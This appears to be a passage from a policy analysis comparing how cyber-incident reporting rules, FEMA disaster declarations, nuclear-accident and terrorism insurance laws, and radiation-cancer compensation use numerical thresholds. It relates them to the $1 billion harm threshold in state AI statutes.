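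Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, less burden and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules, as Mascellino reports. The definition's wording gives critics a fair point. The item on disruption doesn't say that the disruption must be "substantial" or "serious", so a literal reader might report an hour's delay on a packing line. The item on outside access has no measure of severity either. CISA's examples suggest that it doesn't want trivial reports, but a company's lawyers will look first at the text. It isn't yet public whether the final rule fixes this. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

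The proposal did use numbers to decide who must report. It would cover companies above the government's size limits for small businesses, along with some smaller ones that meet tests for their sector, such as water systems that serve more than 3,300 people and hospitals with at least 100 beds. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file roughly 25,000 reports a year once it was running. That is about one report for every 13 organisations, compared with one for every five or six firms under DORA. The American figure is a forecast, and the Chemical Safety Board received half as many reports as it had forecast for its own rule.

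By Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards, a test that companies apply this often should justify the effort of setting figures in advance. That effort was considerable for the EU, whose regulation needed separate thresholds for six groups of services and still covers only the digital sector. A company can also check the European thresholds quickly during an attack, whereas arguing about whether a loss is "substantial" takes up the time of the people trying to stop the attack.

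One CIRCIA trigger needs neither a number nor much judgment. A covered company that pays a ransom after a ransomware attack must report the payment within 24 hours, whatever the amount and even if the attack itself was not substantial. The trigger needs little judgment because whether a company has paid a ransom is a plain fact.

### What a reasonable investor would want to know

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires companies on US stock exchanges to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material". Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, a test that the Supreme Court developed in cases about misleading shareholders.

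The SEC declined to set a figure because some incidents may be material without crossing a financial threshold. A theft of customers' medical records, for instance, might cost little to clean up and still drive customers away for years. Accountants have long used 5 percent of a company's income as a rule of thumb for materiality, but the SEC's staff warned in 1999 that it could only be a starting point.

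Materiality also depends on the size of the company, but it has no fixed ceiling like the one the EU puts on its percentage. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, 5 percent is $1 billion, so an attack that cost it $300 million might not be material. Under the NIS2 regulation, a digital company of any size must report a direct loss above €500,000. The SEC's rule protects investors, so an attack that ruins some of a company's customers without hurting its profits may never appear in the company's filings.

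The SEC defines an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". It first proposed that companies disclose small, separate incidents once they became material together. Companies objected that they would have to keep adding up every past incident, and the SEC limited the duty to related events. Its two examples are the same attacker making many small attacks on a company that are related in time and form, and several attackers exploiting the same weakness.

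The American rule on recurring incidents is broader than Europe's because it can link incidents by attacker as well as by cause, and it sets no fixed period. Suppose a gang steals $80,000 a month from a company for ten months, each time through a different weakness. If the company earns $4 million a year, the $800,000 total is a fifth of its income and very likely material. The European rule would not add up the thefts because each had a different root cause, although the company might have to report individual break-ins on other grounds. The American rule's breadth also creates uncertainty, since two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a ninth theft is part of the series when the thief's link to the gang is unclear.

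A company can also influence when the deadline starts. The four days run from its decision that an incident is material, not from discovery, and the rule requires only that it decide without unreasonable delay. Some companies filed early, before deciding whether an incident was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to put such filings under a different heading so that investors would not assume the incidents were material.

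### $5,000 over a year

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, uses a dollar figure to help decide whether damaging a computer is a felony or a lesser crime and whether a victim can sue the attacker, rather than whether an incident must be reported. One way to meet the test is to show a loss of at least $5,000 "to 1 or more persons during any 1-year period". Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the attack, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost to interrupted service.

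This aggregation rule also covers losses spread over time. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), a company that had broken into a competitor's system argued that each intrusion had to cause $5,000 in losses on its own. The federal appeals court held that the law does not require the losses to come from a single act. The AI statutes, by contrast, count harm only from a single incident, so they may miss a fraud that does its damage slowly through many small incidents.

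Federal prosecutors can also add together different victims' losses if the losses come from a "related course of conduct". If a hacker damages the computers of eight dental practices over nine months and each spends $700 on repairs, the total is $5,600. Only the government can combine losses this way, so a practice that sued alone would probably have to rely on its own $700.

Some harm is hard to measure in money, so an attack also qualifies if it physically injures someone, threatens public health or safety, or damages at least ten computers within a year. Congress added the ten-computer test in 2008, and it suits malicious software that does $20 of harm to each of many people.

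The $5,000 figure dates from 1996, and consumer prices have roughly doubled since then. A company can now exceed it by hiring a specialist for a few days to investigate an incident. A reporting rule with such a low threshold would flood the receiving agency with reports. A low threshold does less harm in criminal law, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring.

### Harm spread over many companies

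The laws differ most in what they add together:

| Law | Test | What it adds together |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 regulation | Any one criterion | One company's losses from the same apparent root cause, recurring within six months |
| DORA regulation | Malicious break-in, or two thresholds out of six | One firm's incidents with the same apparent root cause, recurring within six months |
| CIRCIA proposal | "Substantial" | No formula |
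| SEC rule | "Material" | One company's related incidents, with no fixed period |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | $5,000, or another listed harm | Losses to one or more victims within any one year |

Numerical thresholds and verbal standards both miss some harms to customers. Suppose a cloud company with 2 million users accidentally leaves the medical records of 30,000 of them open on the internet. That is 1.5 percent of its users, which is below the 5 percent threshold for accidents in the NIS2 regulation, so the company would have to report the incident under that regulation only if it met another criterion. Under CIRCIA's proposed definition, 30,000 exposed medical records could well be a substantial loss of confidentiality. European data protection law separately requires companies to report breaches of personal data, so regulators would probably learn of this one anyway. Unlike a count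 of affected users, a verbal standard can take into account that medical records are more sensitive than usernames.

A harder problem arises when one failure does moderate damage to many companies. Almost a third of the major incidents under DORA began with a failure at another organisation, such as a software supplier. Suppose a fault at a supplier costs 500 banks €90,000 each. The total is €45 million, but no bank passes the €100,000 threshold for cost. Each bank has to report the fault only if it passes two of the other thresholds there, such as those for downtime and clients. The American rail rule deals with this by adding up the damage to every railroad in a collision. That is easier for railroads, because two companies whose trains have collided know about each other, while a bank may not know that 499 others have the same fault.

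Somebody who receives all the reports could still make the connection. Under DORA, national authorities pass their reports to the EU's regulators, and a supplier can, under certain conditions, file one combined report for all the firms affected. Outside finance, the exchange works less well. The EU's Court of Auditors criticised the "insufficient exchange of information" about large cyber incidents and blamed it partly on governments that were slow to put NIS2 into national law and on national security laws that restrict what governments can share (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*). Even a perfect exchange would not reveal the fault at the 500 banks, because none of them would have filed a report.

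## Disaster declarations and damage per resident

The EU's cyber rules scale their loss test to a company's turnover. Under American disaster law, officials similarly divide the cost of a disaster by the state's population to help judge whether the state can pay for the repairs itself.

### From the governor to the president

Under the Stafford Act of 1988, the president can declare a major disaster when an effective response is beyond the capabilities of the state and its local governments. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2012) describes the usual steps. State and local officials first survey the damage. If it looks like more than they can handle, the governor can ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to join a second survey, which FEMA can waive after an unusually severe disaster. The governor then asks the president for a declaration,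 certifying that the state has put its emergency plan into effect and needs federal help. FEMA recommends an answer, and the president decides. The governor can appeal a denial.

A declaration can make two main kinds of aid available. Public Assistance pays for clearing debris, emergency work, and repairing public property, such as roads and water systems, and the buildings of some nonprofit organisations. FEMA normally covers 75 percent of these costs, and state and local governments pay the rest. Individual Assistance helps households with needs such as temporary housing. The figure per resident applies only to Public Assistance.

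### California and Wyoming

The eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* starts from $1 per resident and adjusts it each year for consumer prices. FEMA's table, *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds*, ends at fiscal year 2025, when the figure was $1.89. Since October 1, 2026, it has been $2.01 for a state and $5.03 for a county, according to PRIA's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), which summarises the official notices. Both are up 3.4 percent from the previous $1.94 and $4.86.

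FEMA multiplies the figure by the state's population at the last census:

State indicator = residents × $2.01

California has 39.5 million people, so its indicator is about $79 million. Wyoming has 577,000, so its indicator is about $1.2 million. A flood that does $10 million of damage to roads and public buildings costs 25 cents per resident in California, and the state has to cover the damage itself. The same flood in Wyoming costs $17 per resident, more than eight times the indicator.

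The regulation also sets a minimum of $1 million, which FEMA has never raised. In 2012 Wyoming's indicator was $760,895, so the minimum applied there. Since then the indicator has passed $1 million in every state, and the minimum now applies only in places with fewer than about 497,500 people, such as Guam.

Only costs that Public Assistance would cover count towards the total. In August 2011 an earthquake did about $15 million of damage to the Washington National Cathedral, when the indicator for Washington, D.C. was less than $1 million. FEMA decided that the cathedral was not eligible for aid, so none of the damage counted. Damage to private houses doesn't count towards this total either. But the damage Hurricane Katrina did to one water treatment plant in Carrollton, Louisiana, was enough to put the state over its indicator.

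State and local governments can pay far less when a disaster's costs reach the threshold. If a disaster in California has $79 million in eligible costs, it falls just short, and they pay all of it. At $80 million, if the president declares a disaster, they pay a quarter, or $20 million. The extra $1 million of damage saves them $59 million, so finding one more broken bridge could save them a lot of money. A deductible, as in car insurance, would remove this jump, because the federal government would pay a share only of the costs above the threshold.

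FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets a second, much higher threshold of $189 per resident for disasters declared in 2026. Once federal spending on a disaster reaches that level, FEMA recommends raising the federal share from 75 percent to as much as 90 percent. The threshold is about $7.5 billion for California and $109 million for Wyoming.

FEMA also considers heavy local damage that a statewide average doesn't show. A flood that does $30 million of damage in a Californian town of 100,000 people costs 76 cents per Californian but $300 per resident of the town, and FEMA can recommend aid for such a place even if the state's total falls short of the statewide figure. The county figure is a rough guide to these cases and can be very small. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Damage Thresholds by County FY2026* gives $44,609.94 for Forest County, which has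 9,179 people, a threshold exact to the cent that officials compare with a quick damage estimate.

FEMA subtracts insurance from the total, including insurance that the law required and the owner failed to buy. If a flood does $90 million of damage to public buildings in California that should have had $15 million of insurance, FEMA counts $75 million, which is below the indicator. Other disasters in the previous twelve months can help a state's case, since it may have spent its reserves on them. FEMA also gives credit for precautions such as strict building codes. Otherwise a state whose precautions had reduced its damage to just under the indicator could pay more than one that had done nothing.

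### An indicator that usually decides

The Stafford Act bars the government from denying an area aid solely because of an arithmetic formula or a sliding scale based on income or population. FEMA therefore calls its damage-per-resident figure an indicator and lists it as one of six factors. In practice it has mostly worked as a threshold. GAO examined 246 disasters that presidents declared in fiscal years 2008 to 2011, and 244 of them met or exceeded the indicator. FEMA's own count for 2005 to 2014 was 494 of 589. Governors know the figure, and some may never apply if their surveys fall short of it.

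Meeting the indicator does not guarantee a declaration. In the years GAO studied, seven requests above it failed, for reasons such as damage that came from several storms or ordinary wear rather than one disaster. The AI statutes similarly require the harm to arise from a single incident.

FEMA officials told GAO that surveyors sometimes stop estimating damage once the total reaches the indicator. This saves time when the only question is whether a disaster meets the indicator, but it makes the estimates a poor guide to which disasters a higher indicator would exclude. GAO therefore used FEMA's actual and projected spending for that calculation. The Congressional Research Service's *Preliminary Damage Assessments for Major Disasters* (2017) lists more accurate surveys among the options for Congress, along with replacing the per-resident figure and amending the ban on formulas.

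The president doesn't have to follow FEMA's recommendation. From 2004 to 2011, presidents refused 14 percent of requests. *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, an Associated Press analysis by Lieb and Wildeman (2026), reports that Donald Trump had approved about 65 requests in his second term by July 2026 and refused more than two dozen, or over a quarter. That is the highest refusal rate of any president since the data begin in 1989. The gap between parties is wider when states are grouped by their 2024 vote. Trump approved more than three quarters of requests from states that had voted for him and less than half from states that had not. His approvals took a month and a half on average, compared with about three weeks in his first term.

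The White House denied that politics played any part and said that Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than his predecessors did. In his first term, he approved a larger share of requests from states that opposed him. The figures are simple approval rates, so weaker requests could explain some of the gap.

That explanation fits New York poorly. In July 2026 Trump refused aid to New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island for a February snowstorm. Governor Kathy Hochul said that New York's damage was more than double the usual threshold (Roy, 2026, *Hochul appeals Trump denial of blizzard disaster aid for New York State*). The four states appealed for a total of $227 million (Frank, 2026, *Democratic governors appeal Trump's denial of disaster aid*). Exceeding the indicator gives a governor a strong argument for aid but does not entitle the state to it.

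### Thirteen years at one dollar

FEMA began informally using a threshold of $1 in damage per resident in 1986. *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020), FEMA's proposal to change the rule, explains the reasoning. The average American's income was $11,687 in 1983, the latest year with data then available, and FEMA thought $1 of that was a reasonable amount for a state to contribute. The $1 per resident was also close to 0.1 percent of states' general fund spending. By 2012, nobody at FEMA could explain to GAO how the income figure had led to $1.

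The figure stayed at $1 from 1986 until 1999, while consumer prices rose by 51 percent. In 1998 FEMA considered raising it to $1.51, but dropped the idea after hearing from state emergency managers. The next year it wrote $1 into its regulation and began adjusting the figure for inflation. Because these adjustments started from an amount that was already a third too low, the gap has never closed. In fiscal year 2019 the figure was $1.50, when full adjustment since 1986 would have made it $2.32. The pipeline regulator, which had also left its damage figure unchanged for decades, made up the lost inflation in one step in 2021.

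GAO calculated that the 2012 indicator of $1.35 per resident would have been $2.07 if FEMA had adjusted it for inflation since 1986. If it had followed average incomes, it would have reached $3.57 by 2011. Presidents declared 508 disasters with Public Assistance in fiscal years 2004 to 2011. About 127 of them (25 percent) would have missed the inflation-adjusted figure, and about 224 (44 percent) would have missed the income-adjusted one. FEMA officials warned that a sudden correction would be hard on states and preferred to phase it in over several years. For a state with 5 million people, the indicator would have jumped from $6.75 million to $10.35 million.

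A low threshold is hard to raise later because it gains supporters, which in disaster aid are the states that receive the money. The AI statutes' $1 billion threshold is not indexed to inflation, so it will also shrink in real terms. After 20 years of 3 percent inflation, it would be worth about $554 million in today's money. Here, though, developers would probably press for a higher threshold, since the falling real value would widen their duties.

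### Prices or ability to pay

The indicator is meant to measure whether a state can cope, which depends on more than prices. Delaware's indicator was just under $595,000 in fiscal year 1987, or 0.06 percent of the state's budget. By 2018 it had more than doubled to $1.31 million, but the budget had quadrupled, so the indicator was 0.03 percent of it. Delaware could afford to repair far more damage by itself than the indicator implied.

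Population is a crude measure of a state's wealth. Two states of 5 million people have the same indicator, even if one has many profitable companies and the other is poor. GAO suggested using total taxable resources, a Treasury estimate of all the income a state could tax. It includes profits that companies keep instead of paying out, which average income per resident leaves out.

In 2020 FEMA proposed adjusting the damage threshold for each state's taxable resources and raising it to make up for inflation before 1999. In the simplest version, a state with taxable resources per person 20 percent above the average would have to absorb 20 percent more damage per resident before FEMA recommended aid. The agency also wanted to replace census counts, which can be ten years old, with yearly population estimates.

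FEMA argued that its low indicator discouraged states from saving for disasters, since federal money would arrive anyway. Small disasters also took up its staff. When the 2017 season began, nearly 30 percent of its workforce was already assigned to them, and FEMA had to pull people away for hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. The regulation still used the simple per-resident figure in August 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026), FEMA has suspended several proposals to change the indicator after heavy criticism.

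The dollar threshold in the AI statutes does not depend on the victims' means. A $1 billion loss would come to about $25 per resident in California and about $1,730 per resident in Wyoming. A fixed amount makes more sense in the AI statutes than in disaster declarations, because the statutes deal with how dangerous a model is and leave victims' recovery to others.

### The $2.99 proposal

President Trump set up the FEMA Review Council in January 2025, and it approved its final report on May 7, 2026. The council proposed raising the indicator from $1.94 to $2.99, close to the 1986 figure of $1 fully adjusted for inflation. California's threshold would be about $118 million and Wyoming's about $1.7 million. Texas Appleseed, which advocates for low-income Texans, reports in its *FEMA Review Council Report* that the council calculated there would have been 29 percent fewer declarations between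 2012 and 2025 under the higher figure. GAO had found a 25 percent reduction for an earlier period.

Supporters argue that the change would direct federal money to truly catastrophic events and make states take more responsibility, according to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026). The league, which represents city governments, warns that many smaller and rural places would find it harder to qualify. Texas Appleseed objects that the council has no plan for how states would pay for the disasters that no longer qualify. The council also proposes cutting the minimum federal share from 75 percent to 50 percent, which would add to states' costs but needs an act of Congress.

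FEMA could change the indicator without Congress, but it hadn't done so by October 2026, when the figure rose to $2.01 in its usual adjustment. Raising the indicator would not settle the dispute over New York's snowstorm. The law firm Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act* points out that neither the council nor the main reform bill in the House would limit the president's discretion over declarations.

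### Paying on wind speed

The council also recommends replacing most damage surveys with a parametric trigger, which releases money when a physical measurement such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude reaches a set level. Some insurance already works this way. Jamaica received the full payout on such a policy after Hurricane Melissa's record winds in October 2025.

*Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid* (Frank, 2026) describes an example of how the system would work, taken from a December 2025 draft of the council's report. In the example, a Category 3 hurricane hits Florida, and FEMA's model projects $300 million of damage, or about $14 per resident, which is enough for the state to qualify. Florida gets at least half that amount, $150 million, within 30 days of the president's declaration. It could get up to 75 percent, or $225 million, if it had taken steps such as strengthening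 its infrastructure. It can spend the money on any eligible project without asking FEMA first. Under the present system, FEMA approves each project beforehand and reviews the work afterwards, and reimbursement can take years.

The payment depends on the projection, so it will sometimes be too large or too small. If Florida's repairs cost $600 million, the $150 million payment covers a quarter of them. If they cost $120 million, the state has $30 million left over, which the council recommends spending on preparations for future disasters. A state that gets too little would have to ask the president for more, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026).

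Carolyn Kousky, an expert on disasters and insurance, told Frank that the plan would be faster and more flexible for states but could pay out too much or too little. Parametric policies usually cover one kind of danger, while federal law lists 13, from droughts to volcanic eruptions, and each would need its own trigger. Rob Moore of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked whether FEMA would have to define a flood for every river gauge in every state.

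The council's example pays more for a higher hurricane category, but the category can be a poor predictor of damage because it depends on wind speed alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* cites Hurricanes Ike (2008) and Harvey (2017) to show how much damage storm surge and rain can cause. The federation wants rigorous pilot tests first and considers the council's timetable of two to three years unrealistic, partly because some state legislatures, including Texas's, meet only every two years.

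FEMA already has some experience with a physical test. Under a policy it adopted in 2009, a snowstorm counts as a major disaster only if snowfall beats the county's record or comes within 10 percent of it. Snow depth works as a test because the aid pays for clearing, salting and sanding roads, and deeper snow generally costs more to clear. Flood damage depends much more on what people have built beside the river.

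A parametric trigger, such as wind speed, is hard to manipulate. When a state is just short of its indicator, surveyors can look harder for broken bridges, but they can't change the wind speed a weather station has already recorded. Wind speed and pounds of chlorine are both easier to check than the harm itself, but they are less accurate measures of it.

### How much was lost, not who caused it

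None of the six factors for Public Assistance concerns who was to blame. The rules for household aid list the cause of the damage only as one item of survey data that a state may provide. They also let a state report how many people are dead, injured or missing, but set no number that would qualify the state for aid.

The Stafford Act covers natural catastrophes and, "regardless of cause," any fire, flood or explosion. President Obama declared a major disaster over the 2013 explosion in West, Texas, after an initial refusal, although investigators had not determined what started the fire. FEMA must still separate the damage a disaster did from damage that was already there, which is much easier than deciding who was responsible. Some requests have failed on this point because the buildings were already worn out.

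The government can declare a disaster without deciding who is to blame, because taxpayers fund the aid and a declaration assigns no fault. The AI statutes place duties on a particular company, so applying them requires determining whether its model materially contributed to the harm. If attackers used an AI model to blow up a refinery, the governor could request disaster aid within weeks, long before anyone had worked out how much the model had helped. But a cyberattack that emptied thousands of bank accounts would probably not count as a major disaster, however large the losses, because it is neither a natural catastrophe nor a fire, flood or explosion.

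## Compensation laws for nuclear accidents, radiation cancers and terrorism

People who sue over an injury usually have to show who caused it, which can be slow and expensive and, for a cancer that radiation may have caused, close to impossible. Three American laws use numerical thresholds to make compensation easier. After a severe enough nuclear accident, a regulator can take away several legal defences from the companies victims sue. After a costly enough terrorist attack, the government can share insurers' losses. Nuclear weapons workers with cancer receive $150,000 if a calculation that heavily favours them puts the chance that radiation caused the cancer at 50 percent or more.

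### Two tests for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out how claims are paid after a reactor accident. Under the current U.S. Code, a large plant must carry as much private insurance as it can get on reasonable terms. Reactor owners across the industry share claims above that amount, paying up to $95.8 million for each large reactor, with no more than $15 million of that due in any year. Both limits rise with inflation. If claims exceed the total available, Congress has undertaken to review the accident and decide what else to do.

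Victims still have to win their claims, but since 1966 the law has made this easier after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has the power to declare. After a declaration, defendants can't argue that they were not at fault, that the victim's own conduct contributed to the injury, or that they are immune from suit as a charity or government body. They also can't argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. The victim must still prove that they were injured, that the accident caused the injury, and how much it cost them.

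To count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, an accident has to pass both of the tests in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*. It passes the radiation test if anyone outside the plant received, or could have received, more than a set dose, such as 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, including medical scans. An accident also passes the radiation test if it contaminates at least 100 square meters of outside property heavily enough.

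It passes the damage test if any one of these things happens outside the plant:

- five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material;
- one person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million;
- at least 50 people suffer $5,000 or more each, and the total is at least $1 million.

The last item gives extra weight to harm that many people share. A total of $1.2 million is enough if 60 homeowners lose $20,000 each, but a total of $4 million isn't enough if 10,000 people lose $400 each, because nobody has lost $5,000. The dollar figures date from 1968, and the NRC has never raised them, although consumer prices have risen roughly ninefold since then.

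The NRC can start the process itself, and anyone affected can petition for it. If the commission can't decide within seven days of hearing about an accident, it publishes a request for information. It then has 90 days to decide, which it can extend. If it makes no declaration in that time, the accident counts as an ordinary one.

### Three Mile Island

The regulation's drafters set the radiation levels low, so that almost any accident that did substantial damage would also pass the radiation test. The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was an exception. It wrecked the reactor but released little radiation, and the governor advised some people within five miles to leave. By the time of NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), victims had received more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs, which is more than 14 times the $5 million figure.

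The accident still did not meet the radiation test, so NRC (1980) ruled that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The commission's staff had calculated doses for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest, and had added a margin for measurement error. Even those doses were generally about a tenth of the levels in the test. The largest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than a 250th of the test's whole-body level.

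Lawyers for local residents instead imagined an infant who stayed downwind at the plant's boundary for the roughly six weeks in which radioactive iodine escaped. They argued that this infant's thyroid dose could reach the level in the test. The NRC refused to base a declaration on such an unrealistic case, though it said that a reasonable calculation in the "tens of rems" would have been enough. It was consistent for the NRC to use extreme cases to rule out a declaration but not to justify one. An accident that fails the test on absurdly pessimistic assumptions would also fail on realistic ones, but passing on pessimistic assumptions shows very little about whether it would pass on realistic ones.

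The NRC made no finding on damage. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, which are hard to price before a trial, and the NRC doubted that Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation. The evacuation itself would have counted under a test like Europe's for chemical accidents, which multiplies the number of people evacuated by the number of hours. The NRC also took more than a year to decide, although fixed criteria were meant to get victims compensated quickly.

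In 1985 the commission proposed three new versions of the criteria. Two replaced estimates of property damage with effects that officials could assess quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. Utilities objected that lower radiation levels could turn minor releases into extraordinary ones. The NRC dropped the idea in 2000 because it had decided that experts could estimate losses in time, and that the statute required both tests even if they were difficult to apply. Public Citizen, the consumer group that had petitioned for a change in 1979, responded with *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000). Its analyst James Riccio remarked sarcastically that residents now battling cancer would be comforted by the decision.

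### Certified acts of terrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer the coverage again and promised federal help with very large losses. The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. To be certified, an attack must have been violent or dangerous, been intended to coerce the public or influence the government, and caused more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses. Because of the intent requirement, a ransomware attack carried out only for money would not qualify, however much damage it did.

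Insurers' combined losses must also exceed $200 million before the government pays anything. Each insurer then bears a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of policy, and the government pays 80 percent of its losses above that amount.

Suppose one insurer with $100 million in premiums covers all the losses from an attack, so its deductible is $20 million. If the loss is $195 million, the insurer pays all of it. If the loss is $205 million, the government pays 80 percent of $185 million, or $148 million, and the insurer pays $57 million. This is the same kind of jump as in disaster aid, but it matters less to victims because the insurer owes them the money either way. The government would recover its payment later through a surcharge on commercial policies.

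No Treasury Secretary has certified an attack. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed three people and injured more than 260, and President Obama called it an act of terrorism, but the Treasury did not certify it. Much of the cost was medical care, and health insurance is outside the program, so the losses that count may not have reached $5 million.

Certification would have brought insurers no federal money for losses of that size, and it could have hurt some nearby businesses. If a company turns down terrorism cover, many policies exclude only certified attacks. A shop owner who had turned it down therefore had a better chance of being paid under an ordinary policy if the Treasury did not certify the attack.

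The program expires on December 31, 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway (2026), *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). In September the Senate Banking Committee voted 24 to 0 for a version that runs through 2037 (Hemenway (2026), *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor*). Insurers want a decision well before the deadline because their contracts, and the building projects that depend on them, often run past it.

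### Decisions by one official

Courts can't review the NRC's decision or the Treasury's. *Public Law 89-645* made the nuclear decision "final and conclusive" in 1966. One benefit is that two judges hearing claims from the same street can't disagree about whether the same accident was extraordinary.

The drawback is that victims can do little if the official decides wrongly or never decides. The NRC's failure to decide eventually counts as a refusal, while the terrorism law sets no deadline for the Treasury to certify an attack or refuse to. The official may also have reasons to avoid a declaration, which can cost the government money and attract political attention.

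The state AI laws don't make any official responsible for declaring that a catastrophe has happened. The developer first judges whether an incident did enough harm to count as one. If the attorney general disagrees, the attorney general and the developer may have to argue about it in court long afterwards.

### The chance that radiation caused a cancer

The Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act of 2000 covers people who built American nuclear weapons. Doctors usually can't tell whether radiation caused a particular tumour, because a lung cancer caused by plutonium looks much like any other. So under the U.S. Code, a worker qualifies if the cancer was "at least as likely as not" related to the job, which means a probability of 50 percent or more.

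The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) defines the probability of causation (PC) as the extra risk from radiation divided by the total risk:

PC = extra risk from radiation ÷ (baseline risk + extra risk from radiation)

The baseline is the risk of that cancer in the general population. Scientists often express the extra risk as a multiple of the baseline, which they call the excess relative risk (ERR). If radiation adds a quarter to a person's usual risk, the ERR is 0.25. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the baseline gives a shorter formula:

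PC = ERR ÷ (1 + ERR)

Suppose 40 out of 1,000 people would normally get a certain cancer, and 1,000 workers all received a radiation dose with an excess relative risk (ERR) of 0.25. The radiation adds 10 cancers, for a total of 50. The probability that it caused any one worker's cancer is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent, which matches 0.25 ÷ 1.25. The probability reaches 50 percent when the ERR is 1, which means radiation doubles the usual risk.

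The method depends on knowing how common each cancer is without radiation, and nobody has comparably good statistics on how often the attacks that worry AI lawmakers would happen without AI.

### Ninety-nine percent and fifty percent

The worker would lose on those figures. But Congress told officials to use the upper end of the uncertainty range, the "upper 99 percent confidence interval", instead of the best estimate.

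The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) first estimates the worker's radiation dose for each year on the job, with an uncertainty range for each estimate. The Department of Labor enters these doses into a computer program, along with the worker's sex, year of birth, type of cancer, date of diagnosis and, for lung cancer, smoking history. Smoking raises the baseline risk of lung cancer, so the same extra risk from radiation makes up a smaller share of a smoker's total risk.

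The program's models are based mostly on data from Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs. Most survivors received their dose in an instant, while American weapons workers often received small doses over many years, sometimes from different kinds of radiation. The program therefore repeats its calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain quantity and uses the 99th percentile, the value that only 1 percent of the results exceed.

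In the example, the best estimate of the ERR is 0.25, but the 99th percentile might be 1.1. The probability of causation is then 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 52 percent. This exceeds the 50 percent threshold, so the Department of Labor pays the worker, even though the best estimate of the probability of causation is 20 percent. The worker receives $150,000 plus the cost of treating the cancer, according to NIOSH's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)*.

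Uncertainty helps the worker. If better records lowered the upper bound to an ERR of 0.75, the probability would be 43 percent and the worker would get nothing, even though the best estimate had not changed. After Three Mile Island, an upper bound worked against claimants, because the NRC used it to show that the accident did not meet the threshold.

Other rules also favour the worker. If doctors find a cancer that has spread but not where it began, the department runs the calculation for each likely origin and uses the highest result. It does much the same for leukemia, which has several risk models. A worker with more than one separate cancer gets a combined probability, which is the chance that radiation caused at least one of them:

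Combined PC = 1 − (1 − first PC) × (1 − second PC)

If a person has two cancers, each with a 30 percent probability of having been caused by radiation, the probability that radiation caused at least one of them is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. The two cancers together therefore qualify for a payment, although neither would alone.

A radiation dose can qualify someone for compensation even if regulators don't consider it dangerous. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) notes that the compensation rules are not new radiation protection standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attached a similar warning to its criteria for accidents. Both agencies were trying to stop people from reading a legal threshold as a safety limit.

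### Who gets paid

Even with these advantages, most claims fail. By July 30, 2026, NIOSH had sent 53,209 dose estimates to the Department of Labor for a decision, and 13,652 of them, or 26 percent, had reached 50 percent probability (Marion-Moss (2026), in *Program Update*). The rates vary enormously by type of cancer. NIOSH (2026) gives figures to February for workers with a single cancer, including these:

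| Cancer | Claims | Share paid |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 6,025 | 61.3% |
| Basal cell skin cancer | 2,985 | 49.6% |
| Lymphoma and multiple myeloma | 2,552 | 37.5% |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukemia | 423 | 32.2% |
| Colon | 1,685 | 6.9% |
| Male genital organs | 7,042 | 3.2% |
| Breast | 1,664 | 1.1% |
| Female genital organs, except ovary | 435 | 0% |

Lung cancer accounts for about 17 percent of these claims but 46 percent of the payments. Cancers of the male genital organs, most of them probably prostate cancers, are the largest group of claims but rarely succeed. Prostate cancer is very common in older men who never worked with radiation, so even a large dose may add little to the risk in relative terms. Workers with two or more cancers succeed 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent for those with one.

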